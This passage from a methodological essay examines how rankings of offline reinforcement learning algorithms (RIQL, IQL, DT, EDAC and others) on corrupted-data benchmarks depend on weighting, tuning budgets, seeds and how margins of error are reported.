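which is zero at w = 0.29. Raising the weight on actions from 25% to just over 29% would put IQL ahead. Under adversarial corruption, the weight would have to exceed 51%.

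DT's average also counts the same result twice, because corrupted observations and corrupted next states are the same thing for it. IQL has its worst results with corrupted next states, and leaving out that column puts it ahead of DT under both random corruption (52.0 against 44.2) and adversarial corruption (41.0 against 40.1). Neither average is obviously right. Corrupted next states are a real risk when data is stored as separate transitions, so they belong in the average there. They can't occur separately when episodes are stored intact, but the separate observation test is then too mild for IQL.

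RIQL's first place is much safer. Among the nine algorithms, it has the highest average for every component under adversarial corruption. Under random corruption, EDAC beats it on actions and DT beats it on observations. EDAC would lead overall only if actions carried more than 92% of the weight, and DT only if observations carried more than 66%. However, without random action corruption, RIQL leads DT by only 55.8 to 54.4.

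These calculations suggest that papers should publish the scores for each component. A user who expects faulty sensors needs different weights from one who expects mislabelled rewards, and neither can apply their own weights without those scores.

### Score or percentage lost?

Ranking by percentage lost can give quite a different order from ranking by score. Under random corruption, the order from smallest to largest loss is BC (0.4%), RIQL (17.0%), IQL (31.2%), CQL (42.3%), SQL (45.0%), MSG (61.5%) and EDAC (68.5%), and τ between this order and the order by score is 0.52. Under adversarial corruption, BC again loses least, at 13.4%, and τ between the two orders is 0.43.

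Behaviour cloning (BC) accounts for nearly all of this disagreement. Without it, the two measures differ only in how they order MSG and EDAC, and τ rises to 0.87 under both kinds of corruption. BC loses little, partly because corrupted rewards and next states can't affect it and partly because its average score on clean data is only about 24.

EDAC and MSG swap ranks for a related reason. EDAC scores higher than MSG under corruption, but its clean score is also much higher (roughly 75 versus 44, inferred from the published percentages), and it loses a larger share of it.

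The two measures also weight the robots differently. BC's scores show that the published percentage is an average of twelve separate percentage losses. Under adversarial corruption, this average is the printed 13.4%, whereas comparing BC's average scores before and after corruption would give 13.6%. The choice of method hardly changes BC's result, but it matters for CQL. At ε = 1, none of the seven algorithms scored above 52.0 on HalfCheetah, while EDAC reached 100.8 on Hopper. An algorithm that fails completely therefore usually loses fewer points on HalfCheetah than on Hopper, but the same percentage on both. CQL failed on HalfCheetah under adversarial corruption, and its average loss of 66.8% is well above SQL's 57.5%, although their average scores differ by only 0.3.

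For choosing an algorithm to run on data of doubtful quality, the score after corruption is more useful than the percentage drop, because it measures how well the resulting policy performs. The percentage drop is better for studying what makes an algorithm fragile. It should be reported with the clean score, since a small drop can mean either that the algorithm is robust or that it already performed poorly on clean data.

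### The same baselines in other papers

Every comparison so far has used scores from one laboratory's experiments. A better test of a ranking is whether other researchers get the same order when they train the same algorithms.

The single-component tables of Yang, Wang and colleagues repeat the earlier paper's scores for most algorithms, so they can't provide that test. Xu and colleagues retrained five of the algorithms on the full medium-replay data, with random corruption at the same rate and scale. Each cell below gives two averages over three robots, first from Yang and colleagues' paper, then from Xu and colleagues'.

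| Algorithm | Observation | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIQL | 39.4, 22.7 | 72.7, 57.8 | 70.5, 60.4 |
| DT | 51.1, 42.1 | 20.7, 52.4 | 60.9, 52.3 |
| CQL | 23.7, 30.6 | 50.8, 25.2 | 57.6, 37.2 |
| UWMSG | 5.0, 8.2 | 65.7, 47.4 | 55.6, 51.3 |
| BC | 21.5, 26.2 | 25.7, 25.0 | 23.8, 28.7 |

Kendall's τ between the two papers' rankings is 0.6 for observation corruption, 0.4 for action corruption and 0.8 for reward corruption. Five algorithms form only ten pairs, so a single swapped pair changes τ by 0.2. For the overall averages τ is 0.6, because DT passes RIQL and UWMSG passes CQL.

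Xu and colleagues argue that UWMSG and RIQL are sensitive to corrupted observations because the data is stored as trajectories, so a corrupted state also enters the critic's targets as a next state. That would help explain why RIQL falls from second to fourth of the five, below BC. It can't be the full explanation, because CQL's critic also depends on the next state and CQL's score went up. RIQL's shorter training in the later paper probably lowered its score as well.

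The action results are harder to explain, because random action corruption works the same way under both storage formats, yet DT comes last of the five in one paper and second in the other. Its HalfCheetah scores are similar in the two papers (36.3 and 35.1), but it scores 10.3 and 59.0 on Walker2d, and 15.5 and 63.2 on Hopper. Xu and colleagues chose DT's size and history length after testing how they affect performance under corruption, so the two papers may have tested quite different versions of DT. If the higher scores are typical, the weakness that nearly lost DT second place in the weighting calculation above is specific to one implementation.

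The two papers differ by 5 points even on BC's scores in the last column, which are in effect clean scores.

The results for UWMSG, which was trained separately for three papers, are more encouraging. In all three, it copes fairly well with corrupted actions and rewards and fails with corrupted observations. Yang, Wang and colleagues got 7.3 with corrupted observations, 47.0 with corrupted actions and 52.8 with corrupted rewards, which is close to Xu and colleagues' results. The pattern of which corrupted components an algorithm can handle can therefore be reproducible even where its overall rank isn't.

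Yang, Wang and colleagues also corrupted all four components at once, and the averages over random and adversarial corruption are new measurements:

| Algorithm | One component | All four components |
|---|---|---|
| TRACER | 59.6 | 24.5 |
| RIQL | 58.1 | 20.3 |
| IQL | 38.4 | 18.3 |
| CQL | 31.1 | 4.7 |
| EDAC | 22.6 | 0.7 |
| UWMSG | 22.5 | 7.1 |
| BC | 22.1 | 16.0 |
| MSG | 15.4 | 7.5 |

TRACER, RIQL and IQL keep their places. Below them the order changes a lot, with BC rising to fourth and CQL dropping to seventh. Without TRACER, τ between the two columns is only 0.24. That figure is unreliable, because EDAC, UWMSG and BC are within half a point of one another in the first column, and reversing their order would raise τ to 0.52. CQL's fall is clearer. It withstood some kinds of corruption but failed completely under others, so it does badly when all four are present.

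### Which results hold up

Comparing each algorithm with BC gives steadier results than comparing whole rankings, since BC needs no critic and its score is a minimum that a more complicated algorithm should beat. For each component, Yang and colleagues report ten settings on medium-replay data, covering three robots at ε = 1 and two at ε = 2, each with random and adversarial corruption. The table shows the number of settings in which each algorithm scored higher than BC.

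| Algorithm | Observation | Action | Reward | Dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIQL | 9 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| IQL | 8 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| CQL | 7 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| SQL | 0 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| EDAC | 2 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| MSG | 1 | 9 | 6 | 0 |

(MSG with corrupted actions and RIQL with corrupted next states each have one tie.)

EDAC and MSG, the two algorithms with pessimistic ensembles of critics, are weak mainly against corrupted next states and observations. They never beat BC when next states were corrupted, and they beat it in only 3 of 20 settings when observations were corrupted. Their averages also make them look weak against corrupted rewards, but they beat BC in half of those settings, and EDAC came fourth of seven on average when the rewards were flipped at ε = 1. SQL never beat BC with corrupted observations even though it doesn't use a pessimistic ensemble, so that weakness isn't unique to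 ensembles.

The narrower claim also has limits. MSG coped well with corrupted next states in Ye and colleagues' milder test, but EDAC collapsed on Walker2d even in that test. The ensembles' strength with corrupted actions also disappears on the medium-expert data, where BC averaged 67.0 with randomly corrupted actions, compared with 39.1 for EDAC and 18.5 for MSG.

IQL reliably beats BC when observations, actions or rewards are corrupted, but it beat BC in only 2 of 10 settings with corrupted next states. A researcher who expects corrupted next states and can't use RIQL would do better with BC.

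The most stable result is that RIQL beats IQL, which it did in 39 of the 40 settings. The exception was Hopper with random observation noise at ε = 2. When Yang, Wang and colleagues at another laboratory corrupted all four components, IQL won two of the six settings, and RIQL's average lead shrank from about 50% to 11%. The lead may also depend on how the tests choose actions from the policy. Offline tests normally use the most probable action. He and colleagues found that RIQL's policy on Hopper gave more weight to extreme actions than IQL's did, so RIQL could lose some of its advantage in a test that samples actions from the policy.

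## How much of a ranking comes from tuning and chance?

RIQL beat IQL in 39 of 40 settings, but Yang and colleagues tuned RIQL separately for each kind of corruption and kept IQL's main hyperparameters fixed. Each score is also an average of only four training runs.

### RIQL's 24 combinations

RIQL has three settings that IQL lacks. The first two are the number of critics, K, and a quantile, α, which determines how cautiously RIQL combines their estimates. Suppose five critics value an action at 200, 220, 240, 250 and 270. With α = 0.5, RIQL uses the middle value, 240. With α = 0.25 it uses 220, and with α = 0.1 it uses 208, which lies between the two lowest estimates. The third setting, δ, controls how RIQL's loss function, the Huber loss, treats large errors.

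Yang and colleagues searched 24 combinations of settings, with two values of K (3 and 5), three of α (0.1, 0.25 and 0.5) and four of δ (0.1, 0.5, 1 and 3). They list a separate choice for each combination of robot, component and corruption type, 24 cases in all. For the same robot and component, the choices for random and adversarial corruption match in only three of 12 pairs. To use the list, someone would have to know which component is corrupted and whether the corruption is random or adversarial, and people with doubtful data rarely know either.

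Yang and colleagues' sensitivity study suggests a simple rule that would reduce the problem. They found that δ = 0.1 generally works best for corrupted states and actions, and δ = 1 for corrupted next states. Their own list uses δ = 1 in five of the six next-state cases, but δ = 0.1 in only five of the 12 state and action cases. When all four components were corrupted, K = 5, α = 0.1 and δ = 1 was the best or nearly the best choice for each setting. That combination can be used without knowing which component is corrupted, but it appears in only four of the 24 listed cases.

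Anyone reusing these values should also check the direction of δ, because the printed formula and the sensitivity study contradict each other. In the formula, δ is the error size above which the loss stops growing quadratically, so a small δ gives a loss close to the absolute error. But the sensitivity study describes δ = 0.1 as behaving like IQL's squared error. A program written from the formula could therefore apply the listed values backwards.

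Yang and colleagues don't state how they chose the winner of each search. They probably used the return in the uncorrupted simulator, the only kind of score they report. Evaluating 24 policies for 10 episodes of up to 1,000 steps each takes up to 240,000 steps, while the whole HalfCheetah medium-replay dataset has 202,000. Someone who could run that many steps could instead have collected a larger dataset with no errors.

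### What the other algorithms received

Yang and colleagues replaced the randomised policy in the official version of IQL with a deterministic one, which generally did better on corrupted data. They don't describe any search over settings for CQL, EDAC, MSG or SQL under corruption.

RIQL also used a deterministic policy in its main results. Yang and colleagues found that a randomised version was more stable and needed less tuning, but that the deterministic version did better on average at higher corruption rates. The main tables therefore show the version of RIQL that gains more from tuning.

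The same search probably wouldn't have closed the gap between IQL and RIQL where it is widest. Yang and colleagues trace IQL's collapse on Hopper with corrupted next states to its squared error and its use of the lower of two critics, and IQL's usual settings change neither. A search could easily matter where the gap is narrow, as on Walker2d with randomly corrupted states, where IQL scored 27.2 and RIQL 28.4.

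Xu and colleagues tuned their algorithm, RDT, less finely. They chose settings for each group of tasks instead of each dataset, and used almost the same ones for random and adversarial corruption. The settings still depend on which part of the data is corrupted. For Adroit, the setting that controls how sharply RDT discounts badly predicted actions is 0.1 when states are corrupted and 10 when actions are. An action with a prediction error of 0.3 keeps 99% of its weight in the first case and 41% in the second. They also turn on action correction only when actions are corrupted, and reward correction only when rewards are.

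| Algorithm | Xu's or Yang's test | Chosen separately for |
|---|---|---|
| RIQL | Yang and colleagues | Each robot, component and type of corruption |
| RDT | Xu and colleagues | Each task group and component |
| DT | Xu and colleagues | Nothing: one network size and history length throughout |
| IQL | Yang and colleagues | Nothing: one pair of main settings throughout |

DT's single size and history length did come from tests on corrupted data, so it received some tuning too.

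Yang, Wang and colleagues compared TRACER with RIQL's published single-component scores, which already include RIQL's separate tuning. They then tuned TRACER further on Hopper and report that its results improved, but those results don't show how the two methods compare with equal tuning effort.

### How the budget can change the winner

A search of 24 settings is reasonable if the user can test 24 policies. In an invented example, algorithm A scores 65 with any setting, while algorithm B scores 40, 60 or 80 depending on which of three settings it gets. Someone who picks one setting at random expects 60 from B and should use A. Someone who can try randomly chosen settings of B in the real environment, with repeats allowed, and keep the best one expects 69 with two tries and 73 with three. B is then the better choice, so the ranking depends on how many settings the user can try.

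Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2022), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, made this argument for offline learning in general. They found that the preferred algorithm depends on how many policies the user can evaluate online, and proposed reporting scores at several online evaluation budgets. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that offline methods often rely on extensive, undocumented online tuning, and propose an evaluation protocol that counts this tuning.

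In the corruption benchmarks, RIQL resembles B and IQL resembles A, but the published tables give only one point for each. The most useful missing number would be RIQL's average with a single setting for all 24 cases. Alternatively, tuning on two robots and testing on the third would show whether the settings carry over to a task they weren't tuned for.

Training length is also a setting that can affect the ranking. In Yang and colleagues' learning curves, some baselines lose much of their performance during training, while RIQL stays stable. A baseline that peaks early would score higher if training stopped at its peak instead of at step three million. But finding the peak requires the simulator, so RIQL's stability is an advantage for an offline user.

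### What the ± means

Scores in these papers come with a margin, such as 65.7 ± 21.1. The margin could be a standard deviation, which measures how much individual runs differ, or a standard error, which measures the uncertainty of their average. With four runs, the standard error is half the standard deviation, so the same margin implies twice as much spread between runs if it is a standard error.

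Yang and colleagues don't define their measure of spread, and Xu and colleagues call theirs "standard variance", but the reported numbers are enough to tell whether each is a standard deviation or a standard error. Suppose three runs score zero and the fourth scores 4m, so the average is m. The standard deviation is 1.73m (√3 × m) if the squared differences are averaged over the four runs, or 2m if their sum is divided by three, the usual correction for a small sample. The standard error is at most m, and no other four non-negative scores with that average can give a larger one.

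On the hardest tasks, CQL scores 4.2 ± 7.2 in one of Yang and colleagues' maze tests, and 2.0 ± 3.5 and 3.4 ± 5.8 in Xu and colleagues' kitchen tests. In each case, the margin is about 1.7 times the average, which is too large for a standard error. Both papers therefore report standard deviations, calculated with the first formula, which omits the small-sample correction.

In one paper, Yang, Wang and colleagues report standard errors for their results with four corrupted components and standard deviations in one figure. Their single-component tables don't define the margins, but the margins for the reused baselines are the earlier paper's standard deviations. A reader comparing margins between the tables would think the runs with four corrupted components were about twice as consistent as they were.

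### A close pair

RIQL scored 65.7 ± 21.1 on Hopper when next states were adversarially corrupted and 51.5 ± 8.1 when they were randomly corrupted. The listed settings are identical for both, so tuning doesn't explain the difference. It is unclear whether adversarial corruption really does less harm here.

To get the standard error of each average, divide the printed margin by √3. (Dividing by √4 would be right if the margins already had the small-sample correction.) This gives 12.2 and 4.7. The difference between the averages is 14.2, and its standard error is

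√(12.2² + 4.7²) = 13.1

With so few runs, a 95% interval extends about 2.8 standard errors in each direction instead of the usual 2, so it runs from about −23 to 51. The data are compatible with adversarial corruption being much milder than random corruption, somewhat harsher, or the same. If the true difference were 14 points and the runs varied this much, an experiment would need about 27 seeds for each kind of corruption to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

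A close reading of a single cell in these tables is therefore rarely worthwhile unless the gap is large or the margins are small.

### Averages are more reliable than cells

Averaging over 12 combinations of robot and component cancels much of the noise. The same arithmetic gives a standard error for one algorithm's lead over another. The rows marked "single" use those 12 combinations and treat TRACER's undefined margins as standard deviations. The last row uses the six results with all four components corrupted.

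| Lead | Corruption | Points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIQL over IQL | Random, single | 16.4 | 1.8 |
| RIQL over IQL | Adversarial, single | 23.1 | 1.9 |
| CQL over SQL | Random, single | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| TRACER over RIQL | Random, single | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| TRACER over RIQL | Adversarial, single | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| TRACER over RIQL | All four components | 4.3 | 2.7 |

RIQL's lead over IQL is about 9 to 12 times its standard error, so four seeds are plenty to establish it. New seeds could easily reverse the order of CQL and SQL, or of TRACER and RIQL when only one component is corrupted. With all four components corrupted, TRACER's 21% improvement over RIQL is suggestive but not conclusive. The improvement is clearest on Walker2d under adversarial corruption, where TRACER scored 17.2 and RIQL 9.2, both with small margins of error.

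These standard errors cover the variation between runs but not the benefit of picking the best of many settings. If all 24 of RIQL's combinations were equally good and Yang and colleagues had picked the highest of 24 four-run averages, the winning score would be too high by about 1.95 standard errors. With RIQL's typical margins, this is roughly 4 points under random corruption and 8 under adversarial corruption. It is a rough upper estimate, since some settings really are worse than others and a search that rules them out finds a real improvement. Subtracting the full 4 or 8 points would still leave most of RIQL's lead over IQL, but these amounts are several times larger than TRACER's single-component lead over RIQL.

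*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends a way to compute such intervals without assuming a bell curve. A program draws four runs at random from each task's four, allowing repeats, and recomputes the overall average. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The method needs individual run scores, which the three corruption papers don't print. Their main tables give an average and a margin for each task, but no interval for the overall average.

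The 2021 paper also recommended the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of all runs before averaging. This can change the ranking. The interquartile mean of the 12 average scores under random corruption, used here as a stand-in for the individual runs, is 22.5 for behaviour cloning, 14.6 for MSG and 8.4 for EDAC. With the ordinary mean, EDAC ties with behaviour cloning at about 23.5, because three very high scores with corrupted actions make up for near-total failure elsewhere. RIQL and IQL hardly change, at 60.3 and 44.3.

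The interquartile mean discards the worst results as well as the best, which is a drawback in a robustness study. It leaves out IQL's score of 1.3 on Hopper with corrupted next states, the collapse a cautious user most needs to see. Such a study should report the worst cases separately.

### Is the corrupted dataset redrawn for each seed?

A seed fixes the random numbers in a run, such as the network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the data. Yang and colleagues' paper doesn't specify whether the seed also determines which 30% of the transitions are corrupted. The instructions for their released code pass a seed to each run but don't make clear whether the program saves one file of adversarially corrupted data per seed or one for all four seeds.

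Whether seeds share a corrupted dataset affects the margin of error. Suppose that the scores of training runs on one corrupted dataset have a standard deviation of 10, and that changing the dataset adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 10 (both figures are invented). If each of four seeds has its own dataset, the standard error of the average is √(200/4) = 7.1, which can be estimated correctly from the spread of the four scores. If all four share one dataset, the standard error is √(100 + 100/4) = 11.2, but the spread of the scores reflects only variation in training and gives an estimate of 5.

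The size of the dataset effect probably depends on how rare the important records are. Corrupting a random 30% of the records will almost always affect between 29% and 31% of 10,000 ordinary Hopper strides. But if only 10 records show a recovery from a certain kind of stumble, there is a 15% chance that at least half of them are corrupted and a 3% chance that none are.

The effect should be larger in Xu and colleagues' tests on reduced data, because they also chose the episodes at random. Their HalfCheetah subset has 20 of 202 episodes, from an agent that improved as it collected them, so a draw could easily favour early or late episodes. All four seeds probably used the same subset. The paper gives one exact size for each subset, such as 32,921 transitions for Hopper, and Hopper's episodes vary in length, so a new draw for every seed would have given several totals.

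That Hopper subset also looks worse than the full data. Its 204 episodes average 161 steps, compared with 197 in the full dataset, and an episode ends when the robot falls. Scores on the reduced data may be low partly because this draw contained more falls than usual.

Training every algorithm on the same corrupted dataset is a good idea because an unlucky draw then affects all of them, but reusing that dataset for every seed hides the uncertainty due to the draw. Researchers could make four corrupted datasets, one per seed, and train every algorithm on the same four. This would take no more training runs than the present design, and the only extra work would be computing the adversarial changes four times instead of once.
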